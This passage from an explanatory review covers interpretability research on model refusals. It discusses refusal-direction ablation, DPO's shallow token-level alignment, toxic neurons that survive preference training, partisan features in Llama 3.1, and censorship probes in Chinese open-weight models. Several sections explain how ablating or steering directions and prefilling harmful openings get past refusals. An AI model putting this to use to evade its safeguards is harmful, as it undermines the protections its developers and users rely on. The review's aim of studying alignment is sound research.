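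The distinction matters because training can change whether a model refuses while leaving its harmfulness signal largely unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. Some prompts designed to get around refusals also weakened the refusal signal more than the harmfulness signal. A detector built on Qwen2's harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model made to filter unsafe content.

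### How an ablation can mislead

An ablation may fail to remove all of the target information, or it may remove other information as well. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned these two problems into measurements. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the property it targets. Selectivity is how little it changes other properties. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measured for probes.)

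Both measurements use validation probes, which the team trained on different data from the probes that guided the intervention. Suppose a property has *k* possible values. After a perfect removal, the validation probe should give each value the same probability. Write *P* for the probabilities it actually gives, *U* for equal probabilities, and δ for the distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Then

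completeness = 1 − (*k* / (*k* − 1)) × δ(*P*, *U*)

For example, a grammatical subject is either singular or plural, so *k* = 2. If the probe still says "singular" with 90% probability after the removal, the distance is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Selectivity compares the probe's probabilities for some other property before and after the intervention:

selectivity = 1 − δ(*P*_after, *P*_before) / *m*

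where *m* is the largest change possible.

In BERT's final layer, two removal methods, including the one that Elazar and colleagues used, had completeness scores of 0.33 and 0.30, and both had a selectivity of 0.78. A method that switched the subject's number between singular and plural had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. Part of the gap in completeness may come from the measurement. Every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so the validation probes weren't trained on activations like the ones that removal produced. Switching a property has a clearer meaning than deleting it, so researchers who can do either should probably prefer switching.

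Low selectivity follows from the geometry. In the earlier example, suppose that another property lies along (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with *v*. Ablating *v* unintentionally reduced that property's value from 5 to 3.2. In general, if an activation lies entirely along a direction with cosine similarity ρ to the ablated one, ablation multiplies its value along that direction by 1 − ρ².

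Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, measured this damage in a small artificial network that represents 16 features with four numbers. They had designed the features, so they could trace each one. When two features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions along the same line, removing B's direction more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. If the two directions are not on the same line, a different kind of linear edit can remove B without damaging A, but it has to stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine similarity between the directions. This minimum is 1.25 when ρ is 0.6 and about 7 when ρ is 0.99.

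Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because other parts of the model compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a model with 7 billion weights on prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport a named athlete plays. The model's attention layers carry information between positions in the text. When the researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which made up for part of the loss. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found something similar in refusal, where some features stayed inactive until others had been ablated.

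Even a clear effect doesn't identify a unique mechanism. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used two methods to rank rows of weights by their importance for refusal, where each row produces one number in a layer's output. Silencing the top-ranked rows from either ranking made models refuse requests involving hate and crime, although the two sets shared only a small fraction of their rows. Eswar and colleagues conclude that each set is sufficient, but don't claim that either is necessary. Joshi and colleagues likewise warn that changing refusals by editing a component doesn't prove that the component is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will extend to new kinds of attack.

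### Controls for ablation and steering

Controls can rule out some of these mistakes. Ablating a random direction tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. This test is easy to pass because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions usually has little to do with what the model is computing. Ablating a direction for an unrelated property, found by the same method, is a stricter test. For example, if ablating the direction that separates formal from informal text also stopped refusals, the effect would seem much less specific to the refusal direction.

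Researchers also need to check general ability, since a broken model may also stop refusing. Removing components can push a network into states that did not occur in training. To control for this, Eswar and colleagues silenced equal numbers of random rows in the same layers, which hardly increased refusals. They also checked that the edited models still wrote fluently, answered harmless requests and did well on other tests.

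These checks are needed even when a direction looks exactly right. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined features that sparse autoencoders had apparently recovered from a network. Up to 77% of these features had no causal effect in a poor autoencoder, and 9% had none in an excellent one. Some of the features without an effect matched their targets almost perfectly.

### When an old behaviour comes back

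Ablation only removes things from a model, so if a model that refused to recite a novel recites it after researchers ablate a single direction, its weights must still contain the text. In that case, training changed the model's routing, the learned step by which a recognised topic leads to answering, refusing or slanting the answer. Steering does add something, but only a few thousand numbers, which is far too few to contain a novel.

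This argument works only if the behaviour that returns is the right one. A model that has stopped refusing may confidently make up an answer. Samanta and colleagues show that more output is easily mistaken for recovery. They trained their network to stop reporting feature B, then tried to bring the report back in two ways, one of which was to restore the output's original bias, a constant added to its score before negative values are set to zero. This raised the AUROC for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815. At a cutoff that gave about 1% false alarms, the network detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it, so the recovery was real but partial.

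The other edit turned negative scores into positive ones. The output grew, as it would in a real recovery, but it was larger for inputs containing only A than for those containing only B. On mixed inputs, the AUROC was 0.159, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Testing only inputs containing B would have made the edit look successful.

For a language model, the equivalent check is whether its answers are correct and better than those of a model that never saw the material. Arditi and colleagues' results only partly meet this standard. They show that the models produced harmful content where they had previously refused, but a classifier's "harmful" label doesn't establish that the instructions in an answer would work.

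### Why a failed ablation doesn't prove erasure

If ablation doesn't restore the old behaviour, the researchers may have chosen the wrong direction. Someone who had tried only Joad and colleagues' single-category directions in Gemma could have concluded that no direction controlled most of its refusals. Several components may also suppress the same answer, later layers may compensate for the removed component, or the prompts may not activate the stored information.

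Samanta and colleagues found that recovery depended on which parts of the network could change during suppression. Restoring the bias worked when they had kept the first layer fixed. When that layer could train at the same rate as the rest, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the hidden activations fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Feature B could weaken even when its own output wasn't penalized, because training the other outputs reduced B's interference with them. However, more flexible probes still found traces of B.

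A very small output can also contain information that is readable without any intervention. In a version of the network with a smoother output function, suppression shrank B's output to about a twentieth of its original size. The output still ranked inputs with B above inputs without it about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.851 compared with 0.853. Restoring the bias made the output larger but didn't improve the ranking, so a tester who looked only for an improvement would have missed the information already present in the suppressed output.

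An ablation that fails to recover knowledge is more informative if the same procedure succeeds on a comparison model that researchers have deliberately trained to suppress that knowledge. The success would show that the method can detect at least one kind of suppression. The failure still wouldn't show that the knowledge is gone from the original model, because further training can change all of a model's weights and might recover something that no change along a single direction could.

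## What preference training changes inside a model

Ablation can show that a trained model still holds an old behaviour, but not why training left it in place. Part of the explanation is the goal of preference training. Developers usually reward good answers and penalise moving far from the starting model. The best balance between the two determines how far the model's outputs should move, but not what happens to its activations.

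### The objective and its solution

For a given prompt, write π₀(*y*) for the probability that the starting model gives the answer *y*, π(*y*) for the trained model's probability, and *r*(*y*) for the reward, a score for how good the answer is. Preference training looks for the probabilities π that maximise

(average reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones:

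KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

The divergence is zero when the two models agree on every answer, and β sets the price of moving away. The best possible trade-off is

π_opt(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for *r*(*y*) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log *Z* − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term is fixed, and the second is zero only when π equals π_opt.

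Suppose a model answers a question about a politician neutrally 60% of the time, evasively 20% of the time and with an insult 20% of the time. The neutral and evasive answers get the same reward, and the insult gets 5β less. Training multiplies the insult's weight by exp(−5), about 0.0067, so the three weights become 0.60, 0.20 and 0.00135. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 74.9%, 25.0% and 0.17%. The insult falls from one answer in five to about one in 595. With a reward gap of 10β it would fall to about one in 88,000, but no finite gap reduces its probability to zero.

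The solution also preserves the ratios between answers that earn the same reward. Neutral answers are still three times as common as evasive ones. Likewise, if a model was four times as likely to give the correct version of a forbidden recipe as a garbled one, and both earn the same low reward, the correct version stays four times as likely.

DPO, the form of preference training that learns from fixed pairs of answers, uses this solution to avoid computing rewards at all. Rearranging it gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares a preferred answer *y*₊ with a rejected answer *y*₋. Training then minimises

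−log σ( β log[π(*y*₊)/π₀(*y*₊)] − β log[π(*y*₋)/π₀(*y*₋)] )

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)). This quantity keeps falling as the gap inside the brackets widens. A developer who trains for long enough on the same pairs can therefore push a rejected answer far below 0.17%, although a language model's final step still gives every possible token some probability above zero.

The training objective depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish between the many settings of the weights that produce the same ones. For example, the small bilingual model that learned to copy an English-only one matched its outputs but still contained knowledge of Korean.

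### Why the change can stop after a few words

Suppose a model has already written the first sentence of a harmful answer, and every way of finishing it earns the same low reward. The formula's factor exp(*r*/β) is then the same for every ending, so it cancels out, and the trained model should finish the answer exactly as the starting model would have. Nearly all of the change is therefore in the opening words, where the model can still avoid the low reward.

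In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They measured how far each chat model's predictions diverged from its base model's at each token of harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

They also found that the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when they started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the same opening reduced the figure from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who say they can't do something rarely go on to do it, and the base models had evidently learned this in pretraining. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect just by making the opening words of a refusal more likely, much as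 the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

In principle, the objective can also change how a model continues after a harmful opening. If breaking off and refusing earns 5β more reward than carrying on, the formula raises a 0.1% chance of breaking off to about 13%. But Qi and colleagues point out that models rarely get the chance to learn this. People who write sample dialogues don't write answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once never produces a harmful opening, so the reward has no effect on what would follow one.

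To supply the missing cases, the team fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on 256 examples in which up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer gave way to a refusal, together with ordinary instructions. They then tested it on answers that already began with part of a harmful text:

| Harmful tokens already in the answer | Harmful completions before | Harmful completions after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
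| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

On a standard test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. So the shallow pattern came from what the training covered, and a modest amount of extra data changed it.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a staged version and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Average suppression over tokens 20 to 100 was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Total suppression was about three times as large with the staged version in all three models tested.

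"A few tokens deep" describes positions in the text, not layers of the network, so a change in the first word of an answer may involve every layer. The model may also still represent harm later in the answer, even when the effect on its output is shallow. For *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and probed the activations at those tokens. These activations separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer got longer, while activations on the answer's own words separated them much less clearly.

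### Toxic neurons that stay in place

Qi and colleagues compared outputs. Around the same time, other researchers traced what DPO does to a model's individual neurons, the simple units inside its feed-forward layers. These layers alternate with the attention layers and process each token separately. Each neuron *i* has two lists of weights. One list, *k*ᵢ, determines how active the neuron becomes, and the other, *v*ᵢ, is what the neuron adds to the model's activation:

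layer output = Σ *m*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, with *m*ᵢ = *f*(*k*ᵢ · *h*)

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small early model. They fitted a probe for toxic language and selected the 128 neurons whose vectors *v*ᵢ were closest to the probe's direction. Several of these neurons made swear words and insults more likely. The team then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, this lowered the model's average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1.

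DPO hardly changed the toxic neurons' weights, and every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations so that they triggered the toxic neurons less strongly. When the researchers made just seven of those neurons more sensitive, toxicity returned to 0.458, with no loss on a standard measure of language quality. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

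The conclusion has held up better than the mechanism. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, repeated the work on four models. They took each model as it was before DPO and changed only chosen neurons, setting them to their average activity after DPO. If DPO worked by reducing the activity of toxic neurons, changing those neurons should have reproduced most of its effect.

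| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | With only 256 toxic neurons changed | With four larger groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium but only about 3% in Llama. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. A little over half of these neurons moved the activation away from the toxic direction and the others moved it towards it, so the overall effect was the difference between two large sums. The four groups in the last column contain only neurons that moved the activation away, so it isn't surprising that changing them sometimes reduced toxicity more than DPO did. Changing them also slightly worsened the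 models' scores on a test of ordinary text.

Lee and colleagues suspected that the β penalty explains why DPO made small changes everywhere instead of large ones in a few places. That is plausible, but the penalty applies to the model's outputs and not directly to its weights. Short training with small steps could produce the same pattern.

### Sparse autoencoders and partisan features

Single neurons are awkward units to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders, which helped to break down the refusal direction, get round this by replacing neurons with features. Each feature *i* has a direction *d*ᵢ in the autoencoder's dictionary, and a weighted sum of these directions approximates the activation *h*:

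*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant and each *z*ᵢ is the strength of one feature. The dictionary may hold tens of thousands of directions, but training makes nearly all the strengths zero for any given token, either by penalising their total or by keeping only the largest few. To interpret a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly and look for a common theme.

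In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) used this tool to study what had happened to political partisanship in Llama 3.1 8B. The base model often produces partisan text. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", it continued "be a disaster for the American people". The Instruct version, which Meta trained as an assistant, described the policy neutrally.

The study relies on a partisan direction that Tam had already found in the Instruct model. A probe fitted to 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress separated Republican from Democratic tweets at layer 18 with an AUROC of 0.935. For the new study, Tam gave both models 84 sentence openings, on subjects from abortion to cooking steak, and measured how far each activation extended along that direction. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

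| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score | −0.500 to 1.253 | −0.011 to 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different features active across the 84 prompts | 706 | 244 |

The features came from an autoencoder with 32,768 directions, of which 64 could be active at once. Tam read the top tweets for the features that best separated the parties and identified five with recognisable political content, such as attacks on President Biden or support for progressive legislation. Some of the five were occasionally active in the base model, but all five were at zero on every prompt in the Instruct model.

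Tam then steered both models at layer 18 along two of the policy features, three style features, and the full partisan direction, using 12 prompts. When steered along the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model described what the programmes are designed to do. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but stopped it from affecting the model's output.

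### Whether the path is really cut

The best evidence against a severed path comes from an earlier experiment by the same author. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) steered the same Instruct model, at the same layer, along the full partisan direction. When pushed left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" by praising a "more equitable and effective" system, and when pushed right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers". General damage would not easily explain why opposite pushes produced opposite opinions. Steering did not always have the expected effect, and the model still opposed repealing Obamacare when pushed right. But activity along the partisan direction could still change what the Instruct model wrote.

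The second paper acknowledges this result and describes it as a way around the model's guardrails. That makes the change conditional, which is a much weaker claim than that the path was cut. The second paper's steering experiments can't settle which claim is right, because the printed examples all use single features. At the strongest setting, steering along the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, while steering along the full direction moved it by 12. Tam notes that the scores moved equally in both models, but this follows arithmetically from adding the same direction to each.

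The examples are also ambiguous. The base model already supported abortion access and diversity programmes before steering, so its progressive answers under the progressive feature show little change in its position. The Instruct model did respond slightly to the progressive feature, mentioning "systemic barriers" facing marginalised groups when it described diversity programmes. Tam gives examples instead of a count or rating of all 360 outputs from each model, so it's impossible to say how often either model shifted.

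The narrower range of scores is also hard to interpret. The probe learned only from the Instruct model's activations, and Tam warns against treating the base model's scores as measures of partisanship. Even the Instruct model's scores are unclear. They averaged 0.169 on the 84 prompts, which is more Republican than the average Republican tweet (0.080), yet the model's answers were neutral. Tam traces most of this offset to the autoencoder's constant *b*, and most of the rest to a feature for formal, list-like writing. A single prompt, about the conservative Heritage Foundation, produced the base model's highest score and accounts for over a quarter of the variance in that model's scores. Without it, their standard deviation would still be about 0.20, so this prompt alone doesn't explain the narrowing.

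This may be partly due to the prompt format. The Instruct model's replies in the second paper read like answers in a chat, whereas in the first paper it continued the sentence. This suggests that only the second study used chat-formatted prompts, though Tam doesn't confirm this or say which token's activation supplied the scores. Chat-formatted prompts all end with the same few formatting tokens. Activations read there would resemble one another more than activations read on the last word of 84 different sentences, and that alone could narrow the scores and reduce the number of active features.

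The five policy features' failure to activate on the prompts in the Instruct model is similarly ambiguous. Tam identified them from that model's activations on tweets, where they respond strongly, so post-training hasn't removed them. They also rarely activated on the prompts in the base model. Tam describes seven activations out of a possible 420, three of them on prompts about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. A fall from seven to zero among hand-picked features is weak evidence of how the model handles politics.

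The study does show that in this one model of 8 billion weights, partisan information is easy to read after post-training and can still influence the output. Llama 3.1's post-training combined fine-tuning on examples, selection of the best sampled answers and DPO, so the study doesn't establish that preference training in particular caused the neutral answers. A better test would fit a probe to each model, use the same prompt format for both, and have raters who don't know which model wrote the text judge the results of steering along each full direction.

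### Small shifts that change many features

The weights barely changed in the toxicity studies, but Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that how much post-training changes a model's internals depends on the measure. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and using software tools. This was fine-tuning on examples, not preference training, and the model had already been through post-training. Chopra then measured the changes in each copy with the same sparse autoencoders, which were built for the original model.

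| Training task | Similarity of activations, layer 22 | Similarity of features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Using tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Both columns give the average cosine similarity between the model before and after training. The columns can differ so much because a feature in these autoencoders is active only when its score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and training lowers a feature's score from 1.02 to 0.98, the feature's value drops from 1.02 to zero, although the underlying activation has barely changed.

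Activations with a cosine similarity of 0.96 can still differ enough to matter a great deal, if the difference points in the right direction. Two activations of equal length with that similarity differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.96) = 0.28 times their length. At 0.98, they differ by 0.20 times their length. In Tam's steering experiments, changes of 15–30% of the activation's length reversed the Instruct model's opinions.

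It is less clear whether they do. Chopra didn't check how far feature similarity falls after a random change of the same size, so some of the drop may come from the autoencoder's sensitivity to any disturbance. Many of the affected features also had no obvious connection to the task. For example, after training on logical inference, 40% of the most disrupted features at layer 22 concerned computer code.

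Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly disrupted early layers, with 30 features changed at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the procedure selected unusual directions of change and then took the ten most disrupted features for each, so these counts reflect three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By the broader measure of feature similarity, safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

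The size of an internal change poorly predicts its effect on behaviour. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on harmless dialogues in nine languages and measured how far training moved the direction that separates harmful from ordinary prompts. In five of the six models, training in English moved it furthest, yet the English-trained versions' rate of complying with harmful requests often changed least. Among the other languages, smaller movements were associated with more compliance in the Llama models and with more refusal in the larger Gemma and Qwen models.

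### Three ways to teach refusal

We learn little from the size of a change, so it is more useful to ask whether training alters *how* a model arrives at its answer. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of teaching base models to refuse. The first was fine-tuning on sample answers. The second added a written explanation, before each answer, of why the request was safe or harmful. The third was ORPO, a form of preference training that raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. ORPO doesn't compare the model with its starting version, so it has no β penalty and the earlier formula doesn't apply to it.

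The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B separately on sample answers, with explanations and with ORPO, then computed a refusal direction for each resulting model. Each method moved the direction away from the base model's, and the three new directions also differed from one another. In every model, the directions from sample answers and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from explanations. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the later middle layers after training on sample answers or with ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with explanations.

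To find out which components mattered, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful and a harmless prompt, copied one component's activation from one run into the other, and measured the effect on refusal. In the results for Llama, positive numbers mean that a component promotes refusal and negative numbers mean that it works against it:

| Training method | Most influential components in Llama | Harmless prompts refused by Llama | Harmless prompts refused by Gemma |
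|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers | One attention head (−0.33) | 59.6% | 36.0% |
| Answers with explanations | The last feed-forward layer (+0.90) | 42.8% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | Spread over several feed-forward layers | 34.4% | 31.6% |

The pattern didn't hold in every model. In Qwen, feed-forward layers dominated with every method used, and in Gemma, training on sample answers and training with ORPO both spread the effect fairly evenly across the components tested. The model's architecture or pretraining evidently matters as well as the method.

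These results are evidence against the idea that post-training always makes the same shallow change to an otherwise unchanged model. But they don't show that three mechanisms produce the same behaviour, because the trained models behaved differently. The last two columns show how often the models refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and in Gemma the rate ranged from 0.8% to 36.0%. Some of the internal differences may just reflect differences in what the models refused.

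The training data differed too. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used 11,179 prompts where the other methods used 20,000. Nguyen and colleagues trained with a single random seed. A second run of each method would show how much two refusal directions differ by chance. Their ranking of Gemma's components was unstable for ORPO, with a correlation of 0.39 when they resampled the prompts, compared with 0.93 after training with explanations.

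The difference between training with and without explanations is the best-supported finding, since it appeared in all three models. The difference may arise because these models, like the reasoning models described earlier, decide whether to refuse only as they write out their reasoning.

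## Political censorship as a test case

Political censorship is easier to study than refusals of dangerous requests because the facts are public. Anyone can check a model's account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which the Chinese army crushed, killing many people. When a model stops refusing a dangerous request, researchers rarely check whether the instructions it gives would work, so they can't easily tell whether it is recalling facts or making them up.

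*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chinese rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality can't fully explain it.

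Many Chinese models have publicly available weights, so outsiders can study their activations. These models sometimes answer a censored question correctly and sometimes refuse it or answer falsely, so they must contain at least some of the facts.

A model can also pick up a slant in pretraining, before anyone trains it to censor. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that state-controlled media influence models through their training data. They also find that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

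### What a perfect probe score meant

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) studied nine open-weight models with 3.8 to 9.4 billion weights. Eight came from Chinese developers and one, Phi-4-mini, from Microsoft. Frank fitted ridge probes to 24 prompts on sensitive subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang and 24 matched prompts on other subjects. The probes scored 100% at every layer tested in all nine models.

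The same method also scored 100% at telling food from technology. In Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, it scored 100% on randomly shuffled labels from the third layer onwards. With 48 prompts and 4,096 numbers per activation, a probe can fit any labelling, so the perfect political scores were uninformative.

A better test trained the probe on five political topics and applied it to a sixth. Averaged over the six topics, accuracy at the best layer ranged from 93.8% to 100% in the eight models tested this way. Probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50% on held-out prompts. Frank picked each model's best layer after seeing the results. Over a range of layers fixed in advance, the average was much lower for two models, at 78.8% for GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and 83.3% for Phi.

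The models' activations therefore contain something that the sensitive topics share, but it may be Chinese politics in general rather than sensitivity. None of the control prompts concerned the Chinese Communist Party, so a probe could pass by detecting the subject alone. Uncontroversial questions about Chinese government would have been a stricter control. Phi also reached 99.0% at its best layer, so a model doesn't need a Chinese developer's censorship training to represent whatever the probe detected.

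Frank ranks evidence from probes in four levels. The weakest is a probe that fits its training examples, and the next is a probe that works on a held-out category. The third is an experiment in which changing the direction changes the model's behaviour. The strongest is an analysis of the mistakes the model then makes, since these may reveal what else the direction represents. The ranking is useful, but evidence at the top two levels is only as good as the intervention that produced it.

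### Detecting, routing and generating

Frank describes three stages between question and answer. The model detects a topic, routing selects a policy such as answering, refusing or slanting, and the model generates text that follows it. On this account, post-training mostly changes the routing and leaves the knowledge in place. Frank presents the stages as a description that fits the results and doesn't claim that anyone has observed them separately in the network.

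The main support is that models with similar probe scores behave very differently. Human raters labelled 128 answers to sensitive questions in Chinese, and an answer could have more than one label:

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

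Two raters agreed perfectly on refusals and well on propaganda, but much less on evasion. The differences between models are large enough to remain despite some disagreement between raters. But they don't show that routing is the cause, because the models also had different pretraining data and may have learned different facts.

Comparing languages within one model avoids that problem, since the weights stay the same. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship, so it evidently held facts that it didn't give when asked in that language.

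Some of the other language comparisons are weaker than they look because the English and Chinese questions weren't equally provocative. The English questions had four levels, from neutral to provocative, while the 16 Chinese questions used only the two most provocative levels. Qwen3-8B refused four questions in each language, which was 12.5% of the English questions and 25% of the Chinese ones. If all four English refusals were to questions at those two levels, the refusal rates on comparable questions would be identical.

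Liu and colleagues varied the setting of a request instead of its language, placing the same activity in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the organising was peaceful and supported the government. General caution is unlikely to explain these differences. The models could tell criticism from organising when asked to, but they also refused some plain criticism of the government, so their refusals didn't follow every distinction they could draw.

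In a follow-up, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the components that turn detection into refusal. One attention head in Qwen3-8B seemed to help start the process, and disabling it weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads tested. But swapping its activation between sensitive and ordinary prompts changed the measured effect by only about 1%.

Phi-4-mini initially refused all 33 harmful requests that human raters scored. It still refused 32 with its equivalent head disabled, but only 8 with ten heads in different layers disabled. So "routing" probably involves many components rather than a single switch.

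### Testing the ablation claim

The claim that censorship hides intact knowledge rests partly on ablation. Frank reports that removing a political direction made three of four models answer accurately. The evidence for this is thin. Human raters scored 32 answers in each condition, pooled across the three models:

| Rating | No ablation | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
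| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% | 43.8% |
| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| Evasive | 18.8% | 12.5% | 15.6% |

Ablating the political direction raised the number of accurate answers from 15 to 17 of 32, and the number of accurate or partly factual answers from 20 to 24. But ablating the safety direction, which Frank computed from harmful and harmless requests, gave 25. The small improvement therefore wasn't specific to the political direction.

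The models also refused few prompts before ablation. On a set of 48 prompts, DeepSeek-R1 refused 4.2%, Phi 6.3% and GLM-4 10.4%. Frank reports that ablating the political direction eliminated refusals in every model, while ablating unrelated directions, such as one for formality, never changed the refusal rate by more than 8.3 percentage points. But for DeepSeek, ablating an unrelated direction changed the rate by 4.2 points, as much as eliminating every refusal would.

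Qwen3-8B refused more often, on 23.6% of 72 prompts, but the effect of ablation depended on how Frank computed the direction. Ablating a direction computed from Tiananmen questions stopped nearly all refusals on that topic, while ablating one computed from eight topics lowered the overall refusal rate by only about four percentage points. Frank also repeated the experiment with separate prompts for choosing the ablation strength and for testing it. None of the ten test prompts had produced a refusal before ablation, so the repeated experiment couldn't show a reduction.

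The strength of the ablation also limits what Frank's result shows. Frank's formula multiplies the amount that ordinary ablation subtracts by a strength α, which leaves 1 − α times the original component, so the component is fully removed only when α is 1. Frank used strengths from 2 to 20 in Qwen3-8B. By the printed formula, a strength of 2 reverses the component at its original size, and a strength of 8 reverses it at seven times that size. Most refusals persisted at 2 and stopped at 8. Stopping refusals with a strong push in the opposite direction doesn't show that the model needed the original component to refuse. The paper doesn't give the strength used for the three-model comparison.

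After political ablation, 39% of Qwen3-8B's answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, and another 20% gave the wrong date. Only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's political direction also carries factual knowledge. That may be true, but 19% of the answers were incoherent, and a strong enough intervention can damage any model, so the errors may instead reflect general damage. A comparison at an ablation strength of exactly 1 would help to separate the two explanations.

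The follow-up supports part of the causal claim. Adding or subtracting a political direction in Qwen3-8B changed how often it refused, and a strong enough intervention reduced refusals on Tiananmen prompts from 100% to zero. A program labelled these refusals, and it was about 97% accurate for this model when checked against human raters. However, Tiananmen was the only one of 15 topics that Qwen3-8B consistently refused, and it refused just 9 of 120 prompts overall. The follow-up also describes the earlier ablations more cautiously, as having changed the output in three of four models.

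The better evidence that these models hold the facts comes from answers they give without ablation, such as GLM-Z1's answers in English. Nearly half of the answers in the three-model comparison were accurate before Frank changed anything.

### How much the models still know

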